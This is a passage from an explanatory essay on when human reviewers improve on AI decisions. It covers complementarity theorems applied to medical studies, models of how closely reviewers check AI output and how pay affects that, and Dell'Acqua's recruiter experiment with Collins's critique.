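The sum also assumes that the person is equally accurate on the cases the AI keeps and the cases it defers. If the cases on which the AI is confident are easy for everyone, the person might be right on 98% of them too. Someone who is right 85% of the time overall would then be right on only about 76% of the deferred cases, and the process would be right 85% of the time, the same as the person working alone. The clinic would save 40% of the person's readings but prevent no additional errors. In general, the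 gain in accuracy is the share of cases the AI keeps multiplied by the difference between its accuracy and the person's on those cases.

Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much human work a deferring AI will save. In a comparison reported in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when working alone, but to reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. Confidence is also hard to use well in practice. Across 260 set-ups, the confidence-based routing rules that Shi, Christ and colleagues tried averaged 0.3 points below the better of the human panel and the AI.

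### When complementarity is possible

These calculations depend on invented error rates. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) looks for conditions that hold for any rates. For each case, it records whether the human's own judgement, the AI and the final decision, in that order, were right (1) or wrong (0). This gives eight possible "reliance patterns". In pattern 011, for example, the human was wrong, but the AI and the final decision were right.

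They then define two kinds of correction:

- **Human correction** holds if, when the final decision follows the human against the AI, the human is right more often than not. In symbols, P(101) > P(010).
- **Algorithmic correction** holds if, when the final decision follows the AI against the human, the AI is right more often than not. In symbols, P(011) > P(100).

Their Theorem 1 covers processes in which, whenever the human and the AI agree, the final decision matches their verdict. Such a process achieves complementarity exactly when both kinds of correction hold.

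The proof is short. The final decision is right in patterns 001, 011, 101 and 111, and the human is right in 100, 101, 110 and 111. Subtracting one total from the other cancels 101 and 111 and leaves

P(final right) − P(human right) = [P(011) − P(100)] + [P(001) − P(110)]

and the same steps for the AI give

P(final right) − P(AI right) = [P(101) − P(010)] + [P(001) − P(110)]

If the final decision always matches the human and the AI when they agree, patterns 001 and 110 never occur and the last bracket is zero. The team then beats the human exactly when algorithmic correction holds, and beats the AI exactly when human correction holds.

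Proposition 3 covers a weak AI, meaning one less accurate than the human. If the final decision respects agreement, algorithmic correction alone is necessary and sufficient for the team to outperform both, because it makes the team better than the human and therefore better than the AI. This makes Ferrario and colleagues' claim testable. An AI may be wrong very often and still improve the process, as long as people side with it against their own judgement mainly when it is right.

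The clinic's careful senior doctor passes this test. The final decision matches the AI's answer rather than the ordinary doctor's for about 456 patients, and is correct for 397 of them. If the senior doctor instead copies the AI in half the disagreements, the final decision matches the AI's answer rather than the ordinary doctor's for about 1,385 patients, and is correct for only 403.

### The colorectal study and six others

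Campagner and colleagues apply their conditions to seven medical studies. The largest is *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022), in which 21 endoscopists diagnosed 504 video clips of growths in the bowel, first without the AI's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, with it. The reliance patterns cover 10,580 readings.

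| Human | AI | Final decision | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 1,126 |
| wrong | wrong | right | 245 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 251 |
| wrong | right | right | 827 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 540 |
| right | wrong | right | 954 |
| right | right | wrong | 173 |
| right | right | right | 6,464 |

Across all rows, the endoscopists alone were right on 8,131 readings (77%), the AI alone on 7,715 (73%), and the endoscopists with the AI on 8,490 (80%). Algorithmic correction held, by 827 to 540, and so did human correction, by 954 to 251. This happened even though human and AI were both wrong on 1,371 readings, about twice the 663 expected if their errors were independent.

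The endoscopists seem to have managed it by judging how confident the AI was. Its diagnosis could change from frame to frame in the video, which they took as a sign of low confidence. When they had at first disagreed with the AI, they switched to its diagnosis 89% of the time if it later seemed very confident and 28% of the time if it seemed very unsure.

This result calls for caution because the comparison had no group that watched the clips twice without the AI. Also, adopting the AI's answer cannot explain 72 (245 − 173) of the 359 extra correct readings, which come from cases where the human and the AI had both been right or both been wrong. A second viewing might explain these and some of the others.

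The AI's 73% is also a strict figure, because it counts as an error every output that an endoscopist found uncertain or did not notice. Reverberi and colleagues put the AI's accuracy at 84.9% with those outputs excluded. When software rather than the endoscopists interpreted the AI's output, the AI's accuracy was 79.3%, even with uncertain outputs counted as errors. By that last measure, the AI was slightly more accurate than the unaided endoscopists, and the team was barely more accurate than the AI.

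This matters because complementarity appeared in only three of the seven studies, and in all three the AI was less accurate than the humans. The percentages in the fifth and sixth columns below follow from the counts that Campagner and colleagues report.

| Study | Human | AI | Team | Human right, AI wrong: final decision right | Human wrong, AI right: final decision right | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
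| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 16% | no |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 41% | no |
| Bowel bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 37% | no |
| Inflamed bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 34% | no |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 81% | yes |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 34% | yes |
| Colorectal growths | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 77% | yes |

Campagner and colleagues' own counts fit poorly with the idea that a weaker AI keeps people alert. They suggest something close to this idea when they describe a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes people's willingness to correct it. In the four studies without complementarity, clinicians who had been right held out against a wrong AI at least 85% of the time. Their main failure was not accepting the AI's correction when they were wrong, so they seem to have ignored the AI too often rather than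 deferred to it too much.

Seven comparisons like these cannot establish a cause, because no study randomly assigned clinicians to a weaker or a stronger AI on the same task. The studies differed in their diseases, images and clinicians, and in whether the AI was real or simulated. Any of these differences could have produced the pattern. The grouping also depends on some small margins. In the X-ray study the humans beat the AI by 3 readings out of 288, and in the study of inflamed lesions the team fell short of the AI by 21 readings out of 4,480.

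Another, simpler explanation does not require anyone's alertness to change. A team has to beat its better member. Suppose people always move a little towards the AI's answers, so that the team's accuracy is somewhere between theirs and the AI's, plus a small gain from catching each other's errors. That gain will not make the team more accurate than an AI that is much better than the people, but it can easily make the team more accurate than the people alone if the AI is only slightly worse than they are.

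The same split appears in Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's earlier meta-analysis of 106 experiments, as summarised in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). Human-AI teams beat their better member by 0.46 standard deviations when the human was stronger, and fell short of their better member by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. The much larger sample makes the pattern more credible but does not explain it. In their newer meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such comparisons do not establish causes, because features of people, tasks and procedures overlap across studies.

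### Double counting and useful distrust

People can also go wrong by treating the AI's output as fresh evidence when it mostly repeats what they already know. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, build a model of this. Each party holds a number of clues about the right answer, and the evidence overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. A person who ignores the overlap adds the AI's evidence to their own, multiplied by a level of trust, t. Their accuracy is then

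Φ( (h + t·a) / √(2(h + t²·a + 2t·a·λ)) )

where h and a measure how much evidence the human and the AI hold, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal curve. The overlap appears only in the denominator, so more overlap always lowers accuracy.

Suppose a doctor has ten equally useful clues and is right 76% of the time (h = 1), while an AI has four such clues and is right 67% of the time (a = 0.4). The results below come from the formula.

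| | Full trust (t = 1) | A quarter of full trust (t = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor already has all four of the AI's clues | 74.8% | 75.9% |
| The doctor already has one of the four | 78.3% | 77.3% |

In the first row the AI adds no new information, and a doctor who trusts it fully counts four clues twice and becomes less accurate. Distrust removes almost all of that harm. In the second row three of the clues are new, and distrust loses some of their value. In this model the AI never harms a doctor who weighs its evidence correctly. A doctor who allowed correctly for the overlap would ignore the AI in the first row and stay at 76%, and in the second row would be right 78.4% of the time, hardly better than with full trust.

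Kong and colleagues show that when a person ignores the overlap between their own evidence and the AI's, harm is possible only if λ, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has, is greater than 1 − t/2, where t is the person's trust in the AI. Even then, the AI must be weak enough. The share must be more than half at full trust and more than seven eighths at a quarter of full trust. Once the AI is strong enough, it does better alone than with such a person. More trust raises the strength at which this happens but makes harm from a weak AI more likely, so no single level of trust is best for every AI.

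Kong and colleagues then estimated these quantities from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker answered alone, then consulted either GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both from 2024, and answered again. Across 2,199 pairs of answers, accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. Workers with GPT-4o reached 85.1%, but GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time. Workers with Llama reached 79.5%, which was not significantly different from the 78.7% Llama scored alone.

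The workers gave the AI about 29% of the weight it deserved. At that level of trust, the model predicts harm only above an overlap of about 0.86, and the measured overlaps were 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, so distrust was not protecting these workers from harm. When Kong and colleagues simulated better-calibrated trust, accuracy rose by 2.6 points with GPT-4o but fell by 1.4 points with Llama, probably because real workers could read the AI's reasoning and spot bad answers, which the simulation could not reproduce. ChatBench is also a poor test of a weak AI, since both models did much better than the unaided workers. In the model, distrust has a protective effect, but this experiment does not yet support it.

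### Why no fixed rule is safe

A clinic that uses a formula to combine honest probabilities from the doctor and the AI can still get less accurate decisions than either would make alone. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that this can happen with any fixed rule that turns the two probabilities into a yes or no, unless the rule essentially always follows the same party. The proof counts all errors equally and assumes that both parties are calibrated, which means that among patients to whom the doctor gives a 60% chance of illness, 60% are ill.

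In a small example, 6 of 24 patients are ill. The doctor gives a 60% chance of illness to those 6 and to 4 healthy patients, and is certain that the other 14 are healthy. The AI gives a 30% chance to the 6 ill patients and to those 14, and is certain that the 4 are healthy. Both are calibrated, because 6 of the 10 patients given a 60% chance are ill, as are 6 of the 20 given a 30% chance.

The two probabilities average 45% for each ill patient, so a clinic that averages them and calls back anyone above 50% misses all 6. It also misses all 6 if it follows whichever of the two is more confident, because 30% is further from 50% than 60% is. The AI alone would make the same 6 errors, but the doctor alone would make only 4, all false alarms. If the clinic sees 24 more patients with the roles of doctor and AI reversed, then over all 48 the doctor alone makes 10 errors, the AI alone makes 10, and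 each rule makes 12.

The theorem leaves one narrow exception, which is that it is safe to follow a calibrated party when it is completely certain. A clinic could therefore let the doctor decide every case except those where the AI is certain it has found an obvious mistake. Being 95% certain is not enough, because the AI may be much less reliable in the cases where the doctor disagrees with it.

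Peng and colleagues identify two other solutions: independent errors, or data on how often each combination of the two parties' judgements and the right answer occurs. The clinic's calculation assumed independence, and the clinic also had a senior doctor re-examine the scan, which goes beyond combining two numbers. A real clinic usually cannot assume independence, so it needs the data.

Amoei and colleagues propose an audit in which clinicians and the AI judge the same cases separately, and the hospital counts how often both are wrong. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, the clinician is wrong on 9.5%, the AI on 7.5%, and both on 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 0.71%, so the overlap is 2.1 times as high. They suggest that a hospital might reject an AI if this ratio exceeds 1.2. If the audit is too small to show whether the true ratio exceeds 1.2,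 the hospital should audit more cases or restrict its use of the AI.

Meeting this standard takes many cases. They calculate that a pair whose errors really were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. The standard is even harder to meet in screening. The imaginary clinic expects only about 6 shared misses among 10,000 patients, and nobody calls those patients back, so it would learn about the misses only by following up people it had already cleared.

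### When the checker makes no mistakes

All of these difficulties come from checkers that can be wrong. Suppose 1% of an AI's answers are right, and a checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. About half of the accepted answers will then be wrong. If the checker never accepts a wrong answer, every accepted answer is right however bad the AI is, though a worse AI needs more attempts to produce one.

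Mathematics now comes close to this. Lean is a programming language in which people or AIs can write proofs for a computer to check step by step. The check does not depend on how the AI found the proof or how many attempts failed first. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) records that OpenAI fully formulated its results in Lean.

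People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such numbers and so no exceptions. A mistake in a definition can make an important theorem empty in the same way. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes matching Lean statements to the original mathematics as a second bottleneck, which emerges as working Lean code becomes easier to produce.

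Experts make such slips quite often. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 recent papers into Lean by hand, and reviewed each translation. AI models then audited the translations and found mistakes in 11 of the 50. For 7 others, the audit found that the published theorem itself was false as stated because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. Browning and colleagues also note that a public collection of 3,604 formal statements had needed 511 corrections of this kind by October 2026.

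*AI4SLT* (2026) describes a Lean library for the theory of machine learning in which three false statements survived several rounds of the AI's own review. The AI kept leaving gaps in the proofs and proposing ever more drastic rewrites until a human found counterexamples showing that the statements were false. So even with a perfect proof checker, people and AI have to check each other's reading of the statement, and it still matters whether they overlook the same mistakes.

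## Incentive models of how much reviewers check

In the clinic calculations, the doctor's sensitivity is 80% whichever AI is in use. But real doctors can choose how closely to check, and they have more reason to check closely when they expect the AI to be wrong. A worse AI could therefore lead to better decisions, and Ferrario and colleagues' argument that low reliability triggers scrutiny depends on this possibility. Several economic models treat the choice of how closely to check as a trade-off between the effort and the risk of leaving an error in place.

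### How a better AI can lead to worse decisions

The simplest model comes from Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a paper that also reports a field experiment with recruiters. In the model, a recruiter has to hire or reject a candidate, and the AI gives the candidate a score s between 0 and 1. Good candidates' scores follow the density a·s^(a−1), and bad candidates' scores follow a·(1−s)^(a−1). The number a is the AI's precision. At a = 1 the scores are random, and as a grows, good candidates cluster near 1 and bad ones near 0. If half of all candidates are good, a candidate with score s is good with probability

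P = s^(a−1) / (s^(a−1) + (1−s)^(a−1))

The recruiter can follow the AI or investigate, which reduces the payoff by C. A correct decision is worth 1 and investigating always reveals the truth, so investigating yields 1 − C. Following the AI yields P or 1 − P, whichever is larger. The recruiter therefore investigates only when P lies between C and 1 − C.

Suppose C is 0.2 and a is 2, which makes the AI right 75% of the time on its own. P then equals s, so the recruiter investigates everyone who scores between 0.2 and 0.8, or 60% of candidates. Without investigating, the recruiter rejects the 4% of good candidates who score below 0.2 and hires the 4% of bad candidates who score above 0.8, so the team is right 96% of the time. The table repeats this calculation for three other AIs.

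| AI alone is right | Candidates left unchecked | Errors among the unchecked | Team is right | Recruiter's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 10% | 14% | 98.6% | 0.81 |
| 75% | 40% | 10% | 96.0% | 0.84 |
| 87.5% | 74% | 5% | 96.3% | 0.91 |
| 97% | 94% | 1.3% | 98.8% | 0.98 |

The team's error rate is the second column multiplied by the third. When the AI's accuracy rises from 65% to 75%, the recruiter leaves four times as many candidates unchecked, but the error rate among them falls by less than a third, so the team makes nearly three times as many errors. Only a very good AI brings the team's error rate back down to what it was with the worst AI.

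The model's weakness is its assumption that a person who tries is always right, which means the AI can save effort but never add accuracy. If the AI produced pure noise, the recruiter would investigate everyone and the team would always be right, so an employer who cared only about accuracy should buy no AI. Dell'Acqua is open about making this assumption to keep the mathematics simple, and expects that without it the curve would be J-shaped instead of U-shaped.

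The result depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose investigating gives the right answer 90% of the time and costs 0.1, so that the recruiter still investigates the same candidates. With no AI, the recruiter is right 90% of the time. With the four AIs in the table, the team is right 89.6%, 90.0%, 93.7% and 98.2% of the time, which leaves almost no case for using a weak AI.

The last column of the table also counts against that case. It shows the value of correct decisions minus the effort of investigating, and it rises with every improvement in the AI. Someone who both did the investigating and suffered from the errors would therefore choose the best AI available. The conflict arises because the recruiter investigates while the employer suffers from the errors.

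The team's accuracy also depends on how reliable the recruiter thinks the AI is. Dell'Acqua proves that underrating the AI never hurts in this model, because it only leads to more investigation. A recruiter who treats the 87.5% AI as if it were the 75% one investigates 50% of candidates instead of 26%, and the team is right 99.2% of the time. Overrating the AI leads to less investigation, and if the recruiter mistakes the 75% AI for the 87.5% one, the team is right only 89% of the time.

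### When checking is gradual or unreliable

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, drops the assumption that checking always works. A worker searches an AI's draft for a mistake and is less likely to find one with each extra minute. The worker stops when another minute of checking is expected to save less than a minute later. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and a missed error takes up 600 minutes later.

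If the AI errs in 20% of drafts, this worker checks each one for about 16 minutes. If it errs in 2%, the worker checks for about 4. In both cases 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. So a better AI makes the work faster but no more accurate, until it errs in fewer than 0.85% of drafts and checking stops being worthwhile. A worse AI brings no gain in accuracy either, at least for a worker who knows the error rate. (If the worker stops at the first error found, slightly fewer errors escape with a worse AI: 0.60% when it errs in 30% of drafts, against 0.84% when it errs in 2%.)

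If the AI errs in 20% of drafts but a worker believes it errs in 2%, the worker checks for 4 minutes and lets errors through in 8.5% of drafts, ten times as many. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer checking company figures. When told that the error rate was 3% instead of the true 30%, the reviewer let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when told the true rate. The reviewer's prompt stated the costs, though, so the result is weak evidence about people.

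Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, also find that the effect of a better AI depends on the worker's beliefs about it. In their model, a worker divides limited capacity among projects, so a better AI lets the worker take on more. Total output always rises with the AI's capability if the worker judges that capability correctly, and can fall only if the worker overrates the AI and reduces effort too much. Unlike Dell'Acqua, they measure the output of the whole system, including how many projects the worker completes, so both results can be right.

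*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a situation in which accurate beliefs are not enough. Workers choose between doing a task themselves, delegating it to the AI unchecked, and delegating it and checking the result. In an example with illustrative numbers, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%, and success instead of failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer.

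Suppose a worker is so bad at spotting the AI's errors that checking isn't worthwhile. Doing the task by hand takes 1 unit of effort and succeeds 75% of the time. If the AI succeeds 65% of the time, handing the task over lowers the chance of success by 10 points, a loss the worker values at 1.4 units of effort, so the worker does it by hand. If the AI improves to 70%, the loss is worth only 0.7 units, so the worker hands the task over and the success rate drops from 75% to 70%. The process is more reliable with the weaker AI, but only because the worker doesn't use it, which brings back the idle-component problem.

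As an illustration, Huang and colleagues fit the model to one clinician's chest X-ray readings. Working alone, the clinician got all 14 findings right in 17 of 38 cases, and the AI did so in 14 cases. With the AI, the clinician got them all right in 15 cases and took about a third less time than alone. The fitted model implies that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. The two-case difference between the clinician's results with and without the AI could easily be chance.

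In these models, workers delegate without checking less often when the employer pays them for checking it can observe, and training workers to spot errors is often the cheapest way to raise quality. Raising the reward for success has mixed effects because it costs the employer money and doesn't always change what the worker does.

### Paying people to look for rare errors

Employers often cannot see whether a reviewer has checked the AI's work. They can pay for correct results instead, but this gets harder as the AI improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on this problem, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. When an AI rarely fails, a reviewer mostly confirms answers that were already right, so it costs more to keep the reviewer vigilant. An employer may then rationally accept occasional failures, delay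 using the AI, or prefer a less reliable one.

A simple calculation, not taken from their paper, shows why reviewers need a larger bonus to check a more accurate AI. Suppose a check takes effort that the reviewer values at $1 and catches 80% of the AI's errors, and the employer pays a bonus for each correct decision. If the AI errs on 25% of cases, checking raises the chance of a correct decision by 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20, so checking is worthwhile only if the bonus exceeds $1/0.20 = $5. If the AI errs on 1% of cases, checking raises that chance by only 0.008, and the bonus must exceed $125.

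Most of that money rewards the reviewer for answers the AI would have got right anyway. The employer pays nearly $125 per case to prevent 8 errors per 1,000 cases, so each prevented error costs about $15,600, although the effort of checking comes to only $125 per prevented error. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) describes a similar effect in investment work, where better AI makes success more likely even when the worker shirks.

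Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises linearly with accuracy, the expected pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/p as the AI's error rate p falls. For other accuracy-based pay rules, their lower bound for a risk-neutral worker grows with log(1/p), which is much slower but still unbounded.

The problem may be less severe in practice than these results suggest. Yin and colleagues assume that pay cannot be negative. A fine of $125 for each wrong decision would give the same incentive as the bonus and cost a careful reviewer about 25 cents per case on average. Their proof for the other rules also requires a single rule to work at every error rate. An employer who knows the AI errs on 1% of cases could pay a bonus only when 100 decisions in a row are correct. A reviewer who checks everything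 would earn it 82% of the time, and one who checks nothing 37% of the time. A bonus of just over $221 would be enough, or about $1.81 per case on average. Under both schemes, the employer must find out which decisions were wrong, and a careful reviewer would still miss the 100-decision bonus almost one time in five.

As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. In a small share of cases, where the right answer is already known, the employer shows reviewers a wrong AI output and pays a bonus for each planted error they correct. In the example above, if 5% of cases contain a planted error, the bonus must exceed 1/(0.05 × 0.80) = $25. Bonuses then average about $1 per case, however rarely the AI errs on its own.

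Planted errors weaken the argument for choosing a poor AI, because they give reviewers the same reason to stay alert without adding real mistakes, provided that someone removes any the reviewers miss. In the clinic, someone must correct a planted all-clear before it reaches an ill patient.

Planting fails if reviewers can recognise the planted cases and check only those. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes, which look natural but are limited in number, or altering correct outputs, which is easier at scale but also easier to detect. Their experiments used real survey and protein data, but the workers were simulated and responded to pay as the theory assumes, so the experiments don't test whether real reviewers respond that way.

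Wharton suggests choosing an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to look for errors. If an AI errs on 25% of one recognisable kind of case and almost never elsewhere, the $5 bonus is needed only for that kind. Clarice's forensic lab restricts its voice-matching tool in a similar way.

### Giving people the final say

Giving people the final say can also motivate them to work harder. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) model an employer who lets either a person or an AI make the final choice. The person can work to learn about the options, and the AI learns about them with some fixed probability. If the AI has the final say, the person's work matters only when the AI has found nothing. A person who has the final say can always use what they learn, so they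 work at least as hard as they would if the AI decided.

Suppose a hiring manager works with an AI that identifies the employer's favourite candidate 60% of the time. The manager values that candidate half as much as their own favourite, and the manager's favourite is worth 80% as much to the employer as the employer's own. With the effort cost that Athey and colleagues use in their main example, the manager learns enough to choose 70% of the time if they have the final say and 40% if they don't. On average, the employer gets 74% of the value of its favourite candidate if the manager decides and 73% if the AI does, so the manager's extra effort roughly offsets their different taste.

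Without the AI, the employer would get 0.80. The manager would have nothing to fall back on, so they would learn enough every time and never fail, like the person without an AI in Dell'Acqua's model. If effort is twice as burdensome, the manager alone succeeds half the time and the employer gets 0.40. Adding the AI then raises the employer's payoff to about 0.67 whoever decides, and any further improvement in the AI helps.

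Athey and colleagues also describe "antagonistic" AI, whose recommendations the person dislikes and therefore works to override. In an example from Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* (2020), a manager who prefers applicants like themselves gets recommendations from an unbiased AI. The manager reads every application to make a case for hiring someone similar. More effort improves decisions only if the person wants roughly what the employer wants.

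### What has to be true

A weak AI leads reviewers to check carefully only if they know it is weak. The clinic's doctors can't easily learn this, because they seldom hear about the patients the AI missed. Testing helps, but even in Lijo's example, someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that the AI errs in fewer than 0.85% of drafts.

Reviewers who check can also miss errors, because a second look at an ambiguous scan may produce the same mistake and because skill can fade. *The Institutional Window* (2026) presents a model in which people regain skill on cases where the AI fails and lose it on cases they don't work themselves. To keep their skill constant, they must work a share γ/(φπ + γ) of all cases, where π is the AI's failure rate, φ the rate of learning and γ the rate of forgetting. If φ is four times γ, that share is 50% when the AI fails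 on a quarter of cases and 96% when it fails on 1%. A weaker AI therefore has the advantage of keeping people in practice, though this advantage shrinks if people also learn from checking correct answers. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, likewise find that more AI assistance can reduce productivity in a model where skill can change.

Reviewers also need time. When Huang and colleagues add a time limit to their model, thorough checking and manual work can become impossible, and workers rely more on the AI. A busy clinic could then get a weak AI's errors without the extra scrutiny.

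Finally, reviewers must have a stake in avoiding errors, through pay, liability, reputation or concern for the patient. If a correct decision is worth less than 0.4 to Dell'Acqua's recruiter, instead of 1, and investigating costs 0.2, then investigating is never worthwhile. The recruiter then always follows the AI, so if the AI is right 65% of the time, the team is too.

The models make different predictions, and experiments could refute each of them.

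| Model | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dell’Acqua | As the AI improves, people investigate less, and over some range the team gets worse | Investigation does not fall, or team accuracy rises at every step |
| Lijo | People who know the AI's error rate let about the same share of errors through whether it is high or moderate | Escaped errors clearly rise or fall with the AI's error rate |
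| Qi and Wang | A better AI reduces total output only when workers overrate it | Output falls among workers with accurate beliefs |
| Huang and colleagues | A better AI can make poor checkers do worse by tempting them to stop working by hand | Poor checkers keep working by hand, or do no worse after they stop |
| Yin and colleagues | With a fixed bonus for accuracy, checking falls as AI errors become rarer, and bonuses for planted errors prevent this | Checking holds up without planted errors, or falls despite them |
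| Athey and colleagues | With the same AI, people gather at least as much information when they have the final say | They gather less |
| *The Institutional Window* | People must work a larger share of cases themselves to keep their skill when the AI is better | The share needed to keep unaided test scores steady does not rise |

To test these predictions, an experimenter would have to randomly vary the AI's accuracy, record how accurate people believe it is, and measure both how much they check and how often their final answers are right. An experimenter who measured only final accuracy could not tell a reviewer who stopped checking from one who checked and missed the error.

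## Experiments that vary the AI's reliability

Dell'Acqua ran an experiment to test a model in which recruiters investigate less as their AI improves. The participants were 181 professional recruiters, each randomly assigned to work with a better AI, a worse one, a perfect one or none.

Each recruiter went through 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview, looking only for mathematical ability. The applications used data from an international survey of adult skills that included a maths test, so every decision had a right answer. Recruiters saw an applicant's name and buttons that each revealed another part of the CV. They earned their normal hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

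The better AI was right about 85% of the time and the worse one about 75%. Both were real algorithms from an earlier study in which some 400 software engineers had tried to predict the maths scores. The 85% AI was the best of these algorithms, and the 75% AI combined two from the middle of the ranking. The "perfect" AI read the answer from the test data.

Dell'Acqua told recruiters in the instructions how accurate their AI was. They judged four applications alone and eight with the AI, and learned after each one whether they had been right. They received no feedback on the other 32 applications, and the main results include only those. After excluding 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, Dell'Acqua had 5,184 decisions to analyse.

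### More time but similar accuracy

The table adds the effects that Dell’Acqua estimated for each AI to the averages for recruiters who had none.

| AI | Recruiters followed it | Seconds per application | Clicks per application | Recruiters were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.2 | 8.1 | 72.3% |
| 75% right | 53% | 30.2 | 8.7 | 75.4% |
| 85% right | 74% | 18.8 | 8.2 | 74.4% |
| Perfect | 85% | 18.8 | 8.1 | 84.8% |

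Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 60% longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They made only half a click more, which could easily be due to chance, so it isn't clear that they looked at more of the CV. They may have spent the extra time thinking harder about the same information, or deciding whether to follow the AI.

The time recruiters spent on each application also fits the model less well than the paper's title, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, suggests. In the model, people investigate most when they have no AI. In the experiment, recruiters with no AI spent ten seconds less per application than those with the 75% AI, and about as long as those with the 85% AI. The difference between the two AI groups therefore seems to come more from the worse AI slowing recruiters down than from the better AI making them less attentive.

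The extra time did not clearly make recruiters more accurate. Those with the 75% AI were right one percentage point more often than those with the 85% AI, but a gap at least that large would occur about half the time if the two AIs had the same effect. The plausible effects of having the worse AI range from a 2-point drop in accuracy to a 4-point gain.

The paper's headline result, that recruiters did better with the worse AI, depends on a score that combines accuracy with confidence. Recruiters rated their confidence in each decision, and Dell'Acqua scored the decisions from 1, for an extremely confident mistake, to 10, for an extremely confident right answer. The average was 7.08 with no AI, 7.16 with the 85% AI and 7.37 with the 75% AI. The gap between the two AI groups is at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.06, or 0.05 with further adjustments). Since the two groups were about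 equally accurate, most of this gap probably comes from confidence. Recruiters with the worse AI may have been surer when they were right, or less sure when they were wrong.

Dell'Acqua attributes the benefit of the worse AI mainly to experienced recruiters. Among the 113 who called themselves experienced in hiring, the 75% AI raised accuracy by 3.1 points and the 85% AI by 1.0. Among the other 49, the 85% AI helped more (2.5 points against 0.4). These are rough estimates from small groups. Experienced recruiters also gained less from the perfect AI (10.9 points against 16.8), presumably because they overruled it more often. Medical Economics reports on an essay that likewise describes algorithm aversion as strongest among highly trained experts.

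According to the paper's abstract, recruiters with the worse AI learned to work with it and improved. Their advantage over recruiters with no AI was 3.3 points in the first half of the scored applications and 3.1 in the second, so if they did learn, they did most of it in the practice rounds.

### Collins's objection

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calls the same three accuracies (72.3%, 75.4% and 74.4%) roughly equal and asks what the recruiters contributed. If nobody had changed its recommendations, the 85% AI would have been more than ten points more accurate than the recruiters who used it, and at least as accurate as the recruiters to whom the perfect AI gave every answer. On this view, the recruiters with the better AI interfered too much.

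The arithmetic supports Collins. When a recruiter overrules the AI on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right. Recruiters using the 85% accurate AI were about 11 points less accurate than the AI alone, so they overruled it wrongly about 11 more times than rightly in every 100 applications. If they overruled it 26% of the time, as the table implies, they were right in only about 30% of those cases. With the 75% accurate AI, right and wrong overrulings were almost equal in number. The additional ten seconds did not help these recruiters beat the AI.

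(The 53% in the table is odd. A recruiter who is right 75.4% of the time and an AI that is right 75% of the time must agree on at least 50.4% of yes-or-no questions. Agreement on only 53% would mean that recruiters accepted about 1 in 20 of the AI's wrong recommendations while rejecting nearly a third of its right ones. People who are wrong on 28% of applications by themselves are unlikely to be that good at spotting errors, so the paper may count "following" more narrowly than reaching the same verdict.)

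Dell'Acqua could answer that nobody proposes to leave hiring to an algorithm, and that the conflict between AI quality and human effort matters most where people know things the AI does not. People do know such things in many jobs, but the recruiters in this experiment saw a limited set of facts about strangers and had to guess a test score, which is close to the ideal task for an algorithm. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about jobs in which an attentive person has much to add.

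Collins's other objection concerns the instructions. The two groups received different accuracy figures, but the wording around the figures differed too.

| | 85% AI | 75% AI |
|---|---|---|
| Past performance | "very well" | "well" |
| The company's reaction | "very pleased" | "pleased" |
| Mistakes on close calls | "a few" | "some" |
| Correct recommendations | "vast majority" | "large majority" |

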